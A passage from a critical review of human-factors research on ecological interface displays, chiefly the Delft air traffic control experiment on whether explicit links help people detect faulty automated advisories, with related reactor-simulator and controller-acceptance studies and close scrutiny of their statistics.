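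This is good evidence that a jittery display does not severely impair the people using it. Bijsterbosch cites the study among those on detecting sensor failures, but St-Cyr and colleagues report the speed and stability of control, and a person can control a plant well without noticing that a sensor is wrong.

Noise is also easier to average out and to notice than the faults that sceptics have in mind, such as a constant error. If a thermometer's readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.2 °C. Averaging does not correct a thermometer that always reads 5 °C high. An operator can see noise because it makes the graphics shake, but can miss a constant error and bring the displayed temperature smoothly to 40 °C while the water settles at 35 °C.

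The choice of comparison also matters. *Sensor Noise and Ecological Interface Design* (St-Cyr, 2006), a thesis on the same question, compared the ecological display with a *single-sensor single-indicator* interface, which gives each sensor its own indicator and leaves the operator to combine the readings. If the ecological display does better, that shows that some integration helps, but it is little evidence of which part of the display made the difference.

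Most comparisons of this kind have the same difficulty. An ecological display typically differs from the conventional one in several ways at once:

- It adds information, such as the mass and energy balances.
- It presents that information in graphics that people can read at a glance.
- It groups related items, which makes the means-ends links easier to follow.
- It may use more sensors.

If performance improves with a means-ends display, the sensors, the information, the graphics or the links could be responsible. A conventional diagram with two extra numbers for the balances might do nearly as well. Reising and Sanderson's design separates the effect of the instruments from that of the display, and *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets* (Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr, 2020) returned to that issue. Giving both displays the same sensors rules out the sensors as the explanation,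 but it doesn't separate the effects of the information, the graphics and the links.

### Licensed operators at a simulated reactor

Most of the laboratory work used small simulated plants. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of ecological displays at close to full scale. The test used a simulator in Halden, Norway, that reproduces a working 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, and six licensed crews from the plant it copies. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but only the turbine operators' results counted because the new displays covered only the turbine side.

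The researchers compared three displays. The Traditional display was a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels. The Advanced display kept the same diagrams and added graphics and small trend charts chosen by process experts. The Ecological display followed the full design method, but operators had to use the Traditional display for anything it did not cover. All three used the same alarms.

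After six hours of training and a one-hour refresher, each crew worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures could resolve the disturbance in only three of them. In the others, the crew had to work out a response. In every scenario, the crew spent five to ten minutes monitoring before the first alarm (the detection phase), then 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the disturbance (the mitigation phase).

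Experts had defined good performance in advance, with each item worth up to three points. A process expert awarded the points while watching the operators. The operators also rated how difficult the work was, and the researchers used these ratings to adjust the scores for workload.

The Ecological display had a marked advantage only in the detection phase of the scenarios that procedures could not resolve. Elsewhere the differences between displays were negligible, and display had no significant overall effect (p = 0.41). The combined effect of display, scenario type and phase was significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 per cent of the variance in performance.

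This supports the defenders' reply to the control engineers. The plant's automatic checks gave no warning before the first alarm, and its procedures did not cover the disturbance. Operators had to notice it themselves, and they did better with the Ecological display. An alarm designed for that particular disturbance might have worked better still, but someone would have had to anticipate the disturbance.

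Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to be greatest wherever operators had to solve problems, including in the mitigation phase, but it disappeared in that phase. They offer two reasons. Operators may have spent much of the phase carrying out solutions they had already found, which takes less reasoning. The Ecological display also used the Traditional display's controls, so all the operators took action in much the same way.

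The simulator was realistic, but the evidence is limited. The one favourable result rests on six crews and 18 short periods of monitoring, six for each of the three displays. Lau and colleagues tested seven effects in this analysis. If none of them were real, seven independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still produce at least one significant result about 30 per cent of the time. The pattern partly agrees with the theory, and a second effect, the combination of display and phase, was also significant (p < 0.01). But a larger study could easily find a smaller advantage.

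The experiment also does not resolve the worry about bad data, because the scenarios involved equipment failures and the researchers did not compare performance with true and false sensor readings. A display that helps operators spot a failing pump might not help them spot a failing pressure gauge. The operators were also running the plant themselves, whereas participants in the Delft air traffic experiment had to judge a machine's recommendations.

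### Varying the links themselves

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of means-ends links. Ham and Yoon (2001) compared three displays of a cooling system in a pressurised water reactor. Bijsterbosch reports that performance was significantly better with the display that explicitly showed the links between generalized function and abstract function. For the water tank, such a link would connect the job of heating the water to the heat entering the energy balance. An operator who saw a shortfall in the balance could then directly check the jobs that supply or remove heat.

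Lau and colleagues consider it a limitation that Ham and Yoon did not test all of ecological interface design, which normally relies on graphics such as the DURESS funnel. This partly helps isolate the effect of links, because such graphics cannot explain the improvement. But the amount of information could explain it, since a display that shows how two levels are connected usually has to show more about both.

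Bijsterbosch says that fault detection improved, while Ham and Yoon's title refers to "fault diagnosis tasks". The difference matters because the other experiment found that one display can be better for detection and another for diagnosis.

*Errors in Searching for Abstraction Hierarchy Information* (Burns, 2000) describes three displays of a simulated power plant, all based on the same abstraction hierarchy. The displays differed in how close together they placed linked items in space and in time. Items are close in time if the operator can see both at once or move quickly between them. For the water tank, a picture of the heating element and a bar for the heat input could appear in the same place on two successive pages, which keeps them close in space but apart in time. They could also appear on one page, either at opposite ends or side by side.

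Burns first asked people to search for information that required them to follow the links. Both their accuracy and the kinds of error they made differed significantly between the displays. In a related experiment she compared the same three arrangements on the detection and diagnosis of faults:

| Linked items close in space | Linked items close in time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fastest detection |
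| No | Yes | Best at neither |
| Yes | Yes | Fastest and most accurate diagnosis |

All three displays were ecological, so the results don't show whether ecological displays work better than conventional ones, but they do show that the arrangement of linked items matters. The participants in Burns's and Ham and Yoon's studies were university students, and Lau and colleagues caution that students might behave differently from plant operators.

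### Why the fastest detection came with a different layout

A fault is easier to notice on a less crowded display, because the operator only needs to see that something has changed. But explaining the fault requires comparing items at different levels, which is easier when those items are next to each other.

Some invented numbers show how this could produce Burns's result. Suppose the tank's display has 60 items, either all on one screen or spread over three pages of 20. Because faults affect the levels above them, some sign of the fault appears on whichever page is open. If an operator takes half a second to check each item and finds the sign halfway through on average, detection takes 15 seconds on the single screen and 5 seconds on a page of 20. Suppose diagnosis then takes six comparisons between levels. Each comparison takes one second on the single screen, but four seconds when the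 operator has to change pages, so diagnosis takes 6 seconds on the single screen and 24 seconds with pages.

Vicente and Rasmussen anticipated this kind of conflict in 1990, when they noted that designing an interface to make better use of perception might interfere with problem solving. If designers had to choose, they wrote, it would be better to support problem solving, because operators most need help when they have to go beyond the information they are given.

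The difference may also depend partly on when people choose to report a problem. An operator who sees an odd reading on a display with few visible links may report it at once, because investigating further would take effort. If the display showed the linked items side by side, the same operator might check the reading first and report it only if the check confirmed the suspicion. The recorded detection time would then be longer, even if the operator noticed the odd reading just as soon.

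Which layout is better depends on what the operator has to do next. In a plant where any suspicion justifies a safe shutdown, the 10 seconds saved on detection may matter most. A vague suspicion is less useful when a machine has recommended an action, because an operator who rejects the advice still has to choose another action, and without a diagnosis may choose one that depends on the same faulty reading.

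## The air traffic control experiment on faulty advice

In most experiments on ecological displays and faulty sensors, participants ran a plant. In *Ecological Interface Design: Supporting Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017), they judged a machine's recommendations instead. All of them used the solution space diagram, but only half had the explicit links between aircraft and their conflict zones. Both groups had the same sensors and graphics, so these can't explain a difference between the groups. Few of the earlier comparisons could rule out those explanations.

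### Participants, traffic and advisories

The sixteen volunteers all came from the Control and Simulation department of the aerospace faculty at Delft. They were nine master's students, four doctoral students, two assistant professors and a full professor, with an average age of 27. None had worked as a controller. Each had taken part in one to six earlier experiments with the diagram. This shortened the training, but it also means that they had an unusually good understanding of the display, which their own department had developed.

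Eight people had explicit links and eight had only implicit ones. Borst and colleagues kept each person in one group because someone who got used to the highlighting and then lost it might have reported its absence as a fault. They tried to balance the groups by previous experience.

Each participant completed runs with low-complexity and high-complexity traffic, both with and without a fault. About 11 aircraft were in the sector at any time, all at 29,000 feet and unable to climb or descend. Low-complexity traffic followed organised routes that crossed near the centre, while the crossing points in high-complexity traffic were scattered, which left less room to manoeuvre. In his thesis on the experiment, Bijsterbosch reports that his measure of free space on the diagrams averaged 0.72 in the low-complexity runs and 0.51 in the high-complexity runs.

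The simulation ran at three times normal speed, so each 30-second advisory covered 90 seconds of flight. A run lasted 195 seconds, enough for four advisories with short breaks between them. Participants first moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the advisory, then clicked to accept or reject it. The software carried out any advisory they left unanswered. The researchers scripted the advisories so that everyone saw the same ones at the same times, but told participants that a computer had generated them.

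Some advisories resolved a conflict. Others were exit clearances, which sent an aircraft towards the point where it should leave the sector.

| | Run without a fault | Run with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Right conflict advisories | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong conflict advisories | 0 | 3 |
| Right exit clearances | 2 | 1 |
| Fewest manual commands needed | 2 | 6 |

In each fault run, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one, and the three wrong advisories pointed into the resulting false gap.

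Across the four kinds of run, six of the ten conflict advisories were wrong, and right and wrong conflict advice never appeared in the same run. A participant who rejected all conflict advice without looking at it would have been right more often than not. Participants had also seen two position errors during training, so they knew to look for them. The researchers mixed in runs without advisories to make faults seem rarer, but half of the runs with advisories had a fault, which gave participants far more reason to look for one than a working controller would have.

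Participants could open any aircraft's diagram at any time, but they could steer an aircraft only after it had received an advisory. The aircraft then stayed under their control whether they accepted the advisory, rejected it or let it expire. If they accepted conflict advice, they later had to steer the aircraft back towards its exit manually, and if they rejected it, they had to resolve the conflict manually as well.

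### Six predictions

Borst and colleagues predicted that, compared with the implicit-link group, people with explicit links would:

1. accept more of the right advisories and reject more of the wrong ones;
2. agree more strongly with right advisories and less strongly with wrong ones;
3. respond faster;
4. diagnose the fault more often;
5. open fewer diagrams;
6. give fewer manual commands.

They expected these differences to be larger in high-complexity traffic.

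The thesis, published two years earlier, lists different predictions. Bijsterbosch predicted that explicit links would improve fault detection, and that high complexity would harm detection more without them. He also predicted that complexity and faults would raise workload, and that faults would lower agreement, particularly in the explicit-link group. He made no formal prediction about response times, the number of diagrams opened or the number of commands.

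Predictions 3, 5 and 6 therefore appear as hypotheses only in the later article. The researchers may well have held them from the start, since the thesis argues that links save mental effort. But the slower responses and extra diagrams described below contradicted predictions that were first published after the thesis had reported the data.

### Who found the fault

Participants thought aloud during the runs. In the 2017 article, Borst and colleagues counted a participant's comments as a diagnosis only if they identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its broadcast position lagged behind its radar position. They compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants' scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The explicit-link group did significantly better in high-complexity traffic (H(1) = 4.01, p = 0.046), but the groups did not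 differ significantly in low-complexity traffic. This supports prediction 4 and fits the argument that links matter most where many zones overlap.

Bijsterbosch concluded from the participants' comments that both groups could tell something was wrong, but that people with explicit links were better at identifying which aircraft was responsible. The links therefore seem to have helped more with diagnosis than with detection. The highlighting pairs a zone with its aircraft, which people need to locate a fault but not to notice that something looks odd. Burns's experiment had shown a similar difference between detection and diagnosis.

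The measure depends on what participants said, so someone who worked out the fault silently would count as having missed it. Anyone who could see the screen would know which group a participant was in, which could influence how they judged an ambiguous comment.

Some participants noticed the mismatch but explained it wrongly. They thought the aircraft's reported position was off to one side of its track, making its conflict zone wider or narrower than it should be. They therefore believed the advice left too much or too little room but was not fundamentally wrong, so they accepted it and adjusted the aircraft's course by hand. The advice they accepted would bring two aircraft too close together, and because the real fault was still there, they had to intervene again moments later.

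### Who rejected the wrong advice

Both groups accepted most of the right advice. As predicted, the explicit-link group rejected more of the wrong advice, but Borst and colleagues found no significant difference, and both groups accepted a lot of it. The thesis gives counts of the mistakes:

| | Implicit links | Explicit links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, low complexity | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
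| Wrong advice accepted, high complexity | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Right advice rejected, low complexity, no fault | 3 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Right advice rejected, high complexity, no fault | 5 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

Overall, the implicit-link group accepted 79 per cent of the wrong advisories and the explicit-link group 60 per cent. The explicit-link group rejected 19 wrong advisories and the implicit-link group 10, but the groups rejected almost the same number of right ones (9 and 8). If the links had simply made people more inclined to reject advice, rejections of both kinds should have risen. However, the comparison is imperfect because the right advisories included many exit clearances, which were probably easier to approve than a turn between two other aircraft.

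Results also varied widely between individuals. One participant with implicit links and two with explicit links rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advisories, while one person in each group accepted every wrong advisory. The two successful participants with explicit links mostly used the quickest method, clicking on the zones near the advisory. Only one other person discovered this method, which Borst and colleagues had deliberately not taught. Training might therefore have made the links more useful, although two people are weak evidence for that.

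In the thesis, Bijsterbosch reports a test statistic of 4.000 with p = 0.406 for wrong advice rejected in high-complexity traffic. In a Kruskal–Wallis test of two groups, a statistic of 4.000 corresponds to p = 0.046, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong. If the statistic is correct, the difference was just significant in the thesis data, though not in the later article.

### Why rejection and diagnosis gave different answers

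In high-complexity traffic, many people with explicit links diagnosed the fault, but they were not as successful at rejecting the wrong advice. This is partly because the researchers scored diagnosis once per run, while each fault run included three chances to reject wrong advice. Someone who accepted the first two wrong advisories and worked out the fault during the third would get full marks for diagnosis but only one out of three for rejection.

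Participants also had little reason to reject advice they knew was wrong. Accepting an advisory gave them control of the aircraft just as rejecting it did, so they could click "accept" and immediately steer somewhere else. Borst and colleagues saw many participants use the buttons simply to gain control, and concluded that acceptance and rejection alone were not a good measure of fault detection.

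Participants also rejected advice without having found a fault in it. Bijsterbosch saw them reject correct advice to leave a larger margin, or reject it and then give almost the same instruction themselves. Those who encountered faults in their first runs tended to hesitate over later advice, even when it was correct.

Some of the wrong advisories also broke the rules of the air, the standard rules for avoiding collisions, because the false gap had to stay open for the full 30 seconds and this left Bijsterbosch few options. A participant who knew those rules could reject such an advisory without noticing the position error.

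Diagnosis is therefore the better measure of whether explicit links help people understand what has gone wrong. But neither measure shows whether the aircraft ended up safe. A participant could accept a wrong turn and correct it quickly enough to avoid harm, or reject it and then steer the aircraft into the same false gap.

The number of losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close to each other, is a more direct measure of safety. Bijsterbosch recorded fewer in the explicit-link group, but the difference was not significant, and the 2017 article does not include this measure. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that links improve diagnosis, but no firm evidence that they prevent losses of separation.

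### Agreement ratings

Participants agreed less with the advice in fault runs than in the others (F(1, 14) = 7.017, p = 0.019). Prediction 2 was that explicit links would widen the difference between ratings of right and wrong advice, but Borst and colleagues found no such effect.

The effect of the explicit links depended on traffic complexity (F(1, 14) = 5.643, p = 0.032). In low-complexity traffic, the explicit-link group generally gave lower ratings whether or not there was a fault. This suggests that they were less satisfied with the advice in general, perhaps because they preferred their own solutions, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

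The lower ratings in fault runs are also hard to interpret because these runs contained three conflict advisories and one exit clearance, while the other runs contained two of each. If people tend to be more critical of conflict advice, ratings would fall in fault runs even if nobody noticed the fault. Borst and colleagues were cautious about the ratings because the scores varied widely, especially in the implicit-link group.

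### Slower responses and more diagrams

Participants answered every advisory before it expired at 30 seconds. In the low-complexity fault run, people with explicit links took significantly longer to respond (H(1) = 3.982, p = 0.046) and opened significantly more diagrams (H(1) = 4.431, p = 0.035). Both results went against the predictions. In the other three kinds of run, Borst and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either measure.

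The response times include more than the time participants spent checking. They had to set the agreement slider before they could answer. If they were already steering another aircraft, they usually finished that first, which added to the response time.

The explicit-link group was significantly slower only in low-complexity traffic, and significantly better at diagnosis only in high-complexity traffic. If the links improved diagnosis by encouraging people to check more, the extra time and the better diagnosis should appear together, so this result weakens that explanation. It does not rule it out, because with groups this small both effects could have occurred in both kinds of traffic and each reached significance in only one.

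People with explicit links also clicked on zones less than the designers expected. Bijsterbosch reports that three of the eight never did so in the measured runs. One participant gave him a practical reason. If a diagram was already open when an advisory appeared, clicks still applied to the old diagram until the participant selected the new aircraft. This extra step may have discouraged people from using the faster method.

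### Commands and workload

The explicit-link group gave 167 manual commands and the implicit-link group gave 182. The difference was in the predicted direction but not significant. The explicit-link group gave more commands that changed only speed (39 against 24), and fewer that changed only heading (73 against 90) or both (55 against 68).

The total number of commands is a poor measure of success, because a low total could mean that someone worked efficiently, missed faults or left the job unfinished. Borst and colleagues calculated a minimum of 16 commands per person, or 128 per group, assuming that the person rejects all six wrong advisories and gives two commands per advisory. Someone who accepted all six and failed to notice the resulting conflicts could put the aircraft back on course with one command each, which would reduce the total from 16 to 10. Three participants gave fewer than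 16 commands, often because they did not steer aircraft back to their exits.

Participants rated their workload after each run. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups or the two levels of complexity. The extra diagrams apparently did not make the task feel much harder, although with so few participants, only a large difference would have been significant.

Workload was significantly higher in fault runs (F(1, 14) = 19.327). These runs also required at least six commands instead of two, so the higher ratings could be due to the additional steering alone rather than to confusion caused by the conflicting positions.

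### How the thesis and the article differ

The experiment appears in the thesis, a 2016 conference paper and the 2017 article. *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failure Diagnosis in Air Traffic Control* (Bijsterbosch, Borst and colleagues, 2016), the conference paper, reported better fault detection with explicit links, especially in high-complexity traffic. All three publications describe sixteen participants and the same display, and they appear to draw on the same sessions, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

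The thesis and the article differ in several ways that affect the results:

| | Bijsterbosch | Borst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of each kind per person | Two | One |
| What counted as finding the fault | Identifying the aircraft | Identifying the aircraft and explaining the lag |
| Effect of links on diagnosis, low complexity | p = 0.027 | Not significant |
| Effect of links on diagnosis, high complexity | p = 0.022 | p = 0.046 |
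| Effect of links on response time | p = 0.051 across all runs | p = 0.046 in low-complexity fault runs only |
| Effect of links on diagrams opened | p = 0.144 across all runs | p = 0.035 in low-complexity fault runs only |

The thesis timetable lists 14 runs in two rounds, lasting two and a half hours including training and breaks. In their article, Borst and colleagues describe only seven runs of about three minutes each, but also give a total of about two and a half hours. This may be because participants completed both rounds and the article uses only one of them.

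The counts in the thesis are similarly unclear. Two repetitions would give each group 48 chances to reject wrong advice at each level of complexity, but Bijsterbosch reports his counts out of 24. They may be averages or come from a single repetition.

Using fewer runs would make a real difference harder to detect. The stricter definition of a diagnosis could have the same effect, because someone who identified the right aircraft but misunderstood its error would no longer count as having diagnosed it. Either change could explain why the advantage in low-complexity traffic is significant in the thesis but not in the article.

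Bijsterbosch also found that the participants as a whole diagnosed fewer faults (p = 0.034) and rejected fewer wrong advisories (p = 0.035) when complexity was high. In the 2017 analysis, complexity had no significant effect on rejections.

Bijsterbosch took the longer response times as a sign of checking, while Borst and colleagues connected them with participants' efforts to take control of the traffic. The thesis also reports longer response times in fault runs (p = 0.006) and in high-complexity traffic (p = 0.002), regardless of group. This fits the idea that people need more time when the advice or the traffic is harder to judge.

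Some of the thesis statistics on these effects are unreliable as printed. The result for links and response time appears as F(1, 14) = 206.249 with p = 0.051, but an F of that size would give a p-value far below 0.001. Bijsterbosch also treated the response times and the number of diagrams as normally distributed and used an analysis of variance, which compares averages. In their article, Borst and colleagues found that their data violated the assumptions of that method and used tests based on ranks instead. The article's analysis of these two measures is therefore safer to rely on.

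### How much weight the statistics can bear

With eight people in each group, an ordinary comparison of averages has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about one and a half standard deviations. The lack of a significant difference in rejections is therefore weak evidence that the links had no effect. If the thesis counts reflect a real effect, explicit links cut the acceptance of wrong advice from roughly four in five to three in five, which would matter in practice.

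The significant results are fragile for the same reason. If each participant either finds the fault in a run or misses it, a gap of three people between the groups never brings p below 0.05 under the test that Borst and colleagues used, but a gap of four usually does. A result of p = 0.046 could therefore depend on whether one participant found the fault, or explained it clearly enough.

The number of tests adds to the uncertainty. Borst and colleagues compared the two groups on response time and the number of diagrams opened, each in four kinds of run, and on diagnosis in two. Three of these ten comparisons gave p-values below 0.05. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, and the lowest was 0.035. The researchers applied such a correction when they compared different kinds of run, but they reported none for the comparisons between groups.

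If there were no real differences and the ten tests were independent, three or more would have p-values below 0.05 only about 1 per cent of the time. But the tests are not independent, because the same sixteen people provided all the data. Opening more diagrams also takes time, so the slower responses and the extra diagrams in the low-complexity fault run may be a single finding.

The diagnosis advantage in high-complexity traffic has the best support and is the effect the theory most clearly predicts. It was significant in both the thesis and the article, even though the article required participants to explain the error as well as identify the aircraft. But both analyses use data from the same small group of people, who already knew the diagram and expected faults. Only a new experiment could show whether professional controllers would gain the same advantage when faults are rare.

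## Why operators responded more slowly and took over control

Unexpectedly, participants in the Delft experiment responded more slowly, and most of the sixteen tried to control the traffic themselves, whether or not the advice was wrong. Explicit links may have contributed to both results, but so may the rules of the task or the participants' attitude to the machine.

### What participants did before the advice arrived

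The task suited participants who watched the traffic, inspected each advisory when it appeared, and accepted or rejected it. Only six of the sixteen participants worked this way. The other ten opened the diagrams of all the aircraft as soon as a run began, using the highlighting if they had it, and looked for conflicts and ways to solve them. When an advisory appeared, they clicked one of the buttons to get control of the aircraft and carried out their own plan.

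Judging by the participant numbers, four of the eight people with implicit links took over control, as did six of the eight with explicit links. If the type of link made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 60 per cent of the time. Explicit links may have encouraged people to take over, but they cannot be the only cause, since people without them did so too.

Some participants who took over still rejected bad advice. The three who rejected all or nearly all of the wrong advisories were among the ten who sought control, while one of the six who worked as expected accepted every wrong advisory. Studying the traffic in advance may have made errors easier to see, or these three may have rejected the advice simply because they already had a different plan.

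Participants also gave about 55 per cent more commands than the minimum needed in runs without a fault, when all the advice was right. In runs with a fault they gave about 20 per cent more, but the minimum was three times as high, so the number of extra commands was similar. This fits the idea that people wanted control in general, not only when they distrusted an advisory. The minimum for fault runs assumes that people reject the wrong advice. Many accepted it, so the true surplus in those runs was probably larger.

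### Six explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Group it applies to | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes time | Both, but more with explicit links | Slower answers go with more checks and more faults found |
| Links reveal more options | Explicit links only | People override right and wrong advice alike, using a wider range of commands |
| The task rewarded taking control | Both | People stop using the buttons to gain control once they can steer freely |
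| The advice clashed with personal style | Both | People accept advice that resembles their own solutions, and answer it faster |
| People resist losing authority | Both | People override a machine even when it recommends their own solution |
| Few people found the efficient search | Explicit links only | People who click on zones answer faster and catch more errors |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A factor that affected both groups equally can explain why participants took over control, but not why those with links were slower than those without.

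### Checking, steering and searching

The response times include both checking and other delays. An operator with links who answered slowly may have been examining the advice, as Bijsterbosch believed, or still finishing a turn for another aircraft.

The first advisory in each run could help to distinguish these explanations. It arrived 15 seconds into the run, before anyone could be steering. If people with links were slower to answer that advisory too, unfinished steering cannot be the reason. The published response times are averages over all four advisories in a run, so they don't show how quickly people answered the first one.

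Interruptions probably did not cause the difference between the groups. Both groups received the same advisories at the same times, and the link group gave slightly fewer commands. Interruptions could have slowed that group more only if its commands took longer or came at worse moments.

An inefficient search may better explain the slower responses. With 11 aircraft in the sector, any of the ten others might be causing a particular zone on the selected aircraft's diagram. Finding the right one by hovering over them in random order would take 5.5 attempts on average, whereas clicking on the zone takes one. The saving would be smaller in practice, because operators can use the zone's direction to decide where to start.

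If an inefficient search caused the delays, they should be longest in high-complexity traffic, where the aircraft are scattered, but the only significant delay was in low-complexity traffic. Two of the three people who used clicking were better at catching errors, but it is unclear whether clicking helped them or whether people who were already good at the task were more likely to discover it.

The accept button sat above the reject button, so it was slightly more convenient for anyone who just wanted control. This layout may have increased the acceptance of wrong advice in both groups, but it doesn't explain the slower answers.

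### What the links add to the options on the screen

Both groups saw the same conflict zones with the same white space between them. Explicit links also show which aircraft causes each zone, which indicates how soon the zone will matter. At a closing speed of 594 knots, two aircraft 15 miles apart meet in about a minute and a half, while two that are 50 miles apart meet in five minutes. A controller who knows that a zone belongs to a distant aircraft can steer an aircraft into it for now and deal with that conflict later.

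Some participants with links did this, but they would have preferred to solve the conflict by steering a different aircraft, which the highlighting had helped them find. The simulator let them steer only aircraft that had received an advisory. They became frustrated and resorted to turning the aircraft they did control into the zones of distant traffic. This created new conflicts, which they solved with further commands, including speed changes.

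That behaviour is the most direct evidence that the links made people prefer their own solutions. It may also explain why the link group gave more speed commands. However, the simulator's restriction partly caused those commands, so people might not give them in a system that let them steer any aircraft.

Seeing more options does not necessarily lead people to reject more advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested two versions of the solution space diagram on nine trainee controllers. One version showed the safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed, so trainees had to scroll to see those at other speeds. The other showed the safe headings at every speed at once. The trainees said the fuller version made the reasons for a solution easier to understand, but they accepted 13 of 18 advisories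 with each version.

Other details resemble the Delft results. Trainees tended to use more speed commands with the fuller version, though three people accounted for most of the difference. When the advice differed from their own way of solving the conflict, their median response time was 13.3 seconds with the fuller version and 10.2 seconds with the simpler one. Unlike the Delft link group, they tended to open fewer diagrams with the fuller version. None of these differences was statistically significant, and a study of nine people could easily miss a moderate effect on acceptance.

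### Advice in the controller's own style

All participants at Delft received the same scripted advisories, so one who preferred to send aircraft behind other traffic might have disliked sound advice to send them in front.

An earlier project, MUFASA, tested the effect of style directly. The researchers recorded how 16 controllers solved conflicts, then presented each controller's own solutions back to them as machine advice, disguising the traffic so that they would not recognise it. Controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster than advice in a different style. They still rejected their own solutions 25 per cent of the time, so a clash of style can explain some rejections but not all.

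In the 2015 study, Westin and colleagues looked for those reasons. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved the same conflict between two aircraft four times. Seven always turned an aircraft to the right, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Regardless of which aircraft they moved, seven controllers always sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers asked the controllers afterwards which crossing they preferred, nobody chose that one, and four chose the opposite.

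A controller's "own style" depends on which features of a solution the researchers compare. A program might copy the choice of aircraft when the controller cares more about which one passes in front. Controllers also vary from one attempt to the next, so they may reject a replay of their own solution because they would solve the conflict differently that day. Matching had only a small effect on the trainees, who accepted 14 of 18 matched advisories and 12 of 18 unmatched ones.

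In the same study, any prejudice against automation did not make controllers override its advice. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed sometimes to another controller and sometimes to automation. They rated the supposedly human advice as safer and closer to their own solutions, although the solutions were identical. But they accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, and two said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

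Those controllers managed the traffic themselves with a machine's help, whereas at Delft the machine was in charge until it issued an advisory. Bekier and colleagues found in 2012 that controllers do not always welcome decisions shifting towards the computer, and the Delft participants may have reacted in the same way. They may also have wanted something to do in a three-minute simulation, or noticed that the buttons gave them control, and their behaviour is consistent with all three explanations.

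### When controllers can see what the advice is aiming for

A European project called MAHALO later varied both the style of the advice and the amount of explanation. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the project's trials with 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden. Because of data errors, the analysis covers only 32 of them. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, and four to six weeks later they supervised an automated agent that recommended headings.

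The advice came from three sources: a model of the individual controller, a model of the group, and a program that looked for an optimal solution without considering anyone's preferences. The amount of explanation also varied across three levels. The lowest level showed controllers only a line for the recommended heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest added a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest.

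The researchers expected controllers to respond more favourably when they saw more of the reasoning. They found no significant overall effect of explanation, and the results leaned slightly in the opposite direction. They also found no significant effect on response time, though one might expect explanation to slow people down if they always spend extra time on extra information.

Matching the advice to each controller's style had mixed effects. In one of the two Swedish scenarios, controllers agreed more with personal advice than with optimal advice. In one of the Italian scenarios, they preferred the optimal advice, and changed the separation it aimed for by 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice. The personal models may have imitated the controllers poorly, since each was based on only six solutions per scenario and most controllers had varied their approach.

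The optimal advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a separation of about 7 miles. In Sweden it came much later and aimed for about 10.5 miles, which controllers often reduced. All these distances are above the 5-mile minimum, so the controllers were disagreeing with safe advice.

Westin and colleagues then divided the controllers according to how close their usual separation was to the target separation in the optimal advice. As the explanation became fuller, controllers whose separation was close to the target generally responded as well as before or better, while the others tended to respond less favourably. Suppose a controller likes to keep aircraft 9 miles apart. A line showing a 15-degree turn may look fine to them, but if the explanation shows that the target separation is 6.6 miles, they have a reason to adjust the turn.

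The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Comparing the two sets of controllers on all seven measures, at each level of explanation in four scenarios, takes 84 tests. If there were no real differences, about four would be significant by chance. The researchers report 11 significant differences, but one was in the opposite direction. In an Italian scenario with the least explanation, controllers with different margins agreed with the advice more. Perhaps they could not yet see the difference, but the researchers did not predict this result.

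### When disagreement with good advice matters

The Delft experimenters concluded that their display posed a dilemma. People need to see the constraints on an advisory to judge it, but a display of those constraints also shows every other manoeuvre they permit, so people are more likely to find one they prefer. MAHALO's results suggest that people who understand precisely what the advice is meant to achieve may similarly discover that they want something else.

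One reply is that such disagreement is harmless when several solutions are safe. In the earlier example, aircraft A could turn 20 degrees either way and stay clear of B. If the machine recommends a right turn and the controller chooses a left turn, the aircraft are just as safe, and the controller may have a good reason, such as a request from the next sector. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they then reject the advice.

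This holds for a single advisory in quiet traffic, but overriding advice adds more work as the number of advisories and aircraft grows. In the Delft simulation, rejecting sound conflict advice took at least one more command than accepting it. A controller who received 40 such advisories an hour and overrode a quarter of them would have to give at least ten more commands, and would also need time to work out each alternative. MAHALO provides limited evidence on workload. In one Swedish scenario with the diagram but no written explanation, controllers whose margins were closer to the advice rated their workload lower (p = 0.004), but the other workload comparisons between the two groups showed no significant difference.

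A change to one aircraft can also spoil the plan for others. If the program has reserved the space on A's left for aircraft C, turning A left creates another conflict. The program can calculate a new plan, but the controller then has to judge new advisories. MAHALO's researchers warn against such "arguing" between human and machine in urgent situations. The conflict alerts that Mulder and colleagues traced to earlier alerts show how easily resolving one conflict can create another.

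Personalised advice would reduce the disagreement, but it can make handovers between controllers harder. The controller taking over has to understand what the previous one was doing and why. Westin and colleagues point out that this is easier when everyone follows similar procedures. If the software learns each controller's habits, the person taking over may inherit a plan they would not have chosen and then start to change it.

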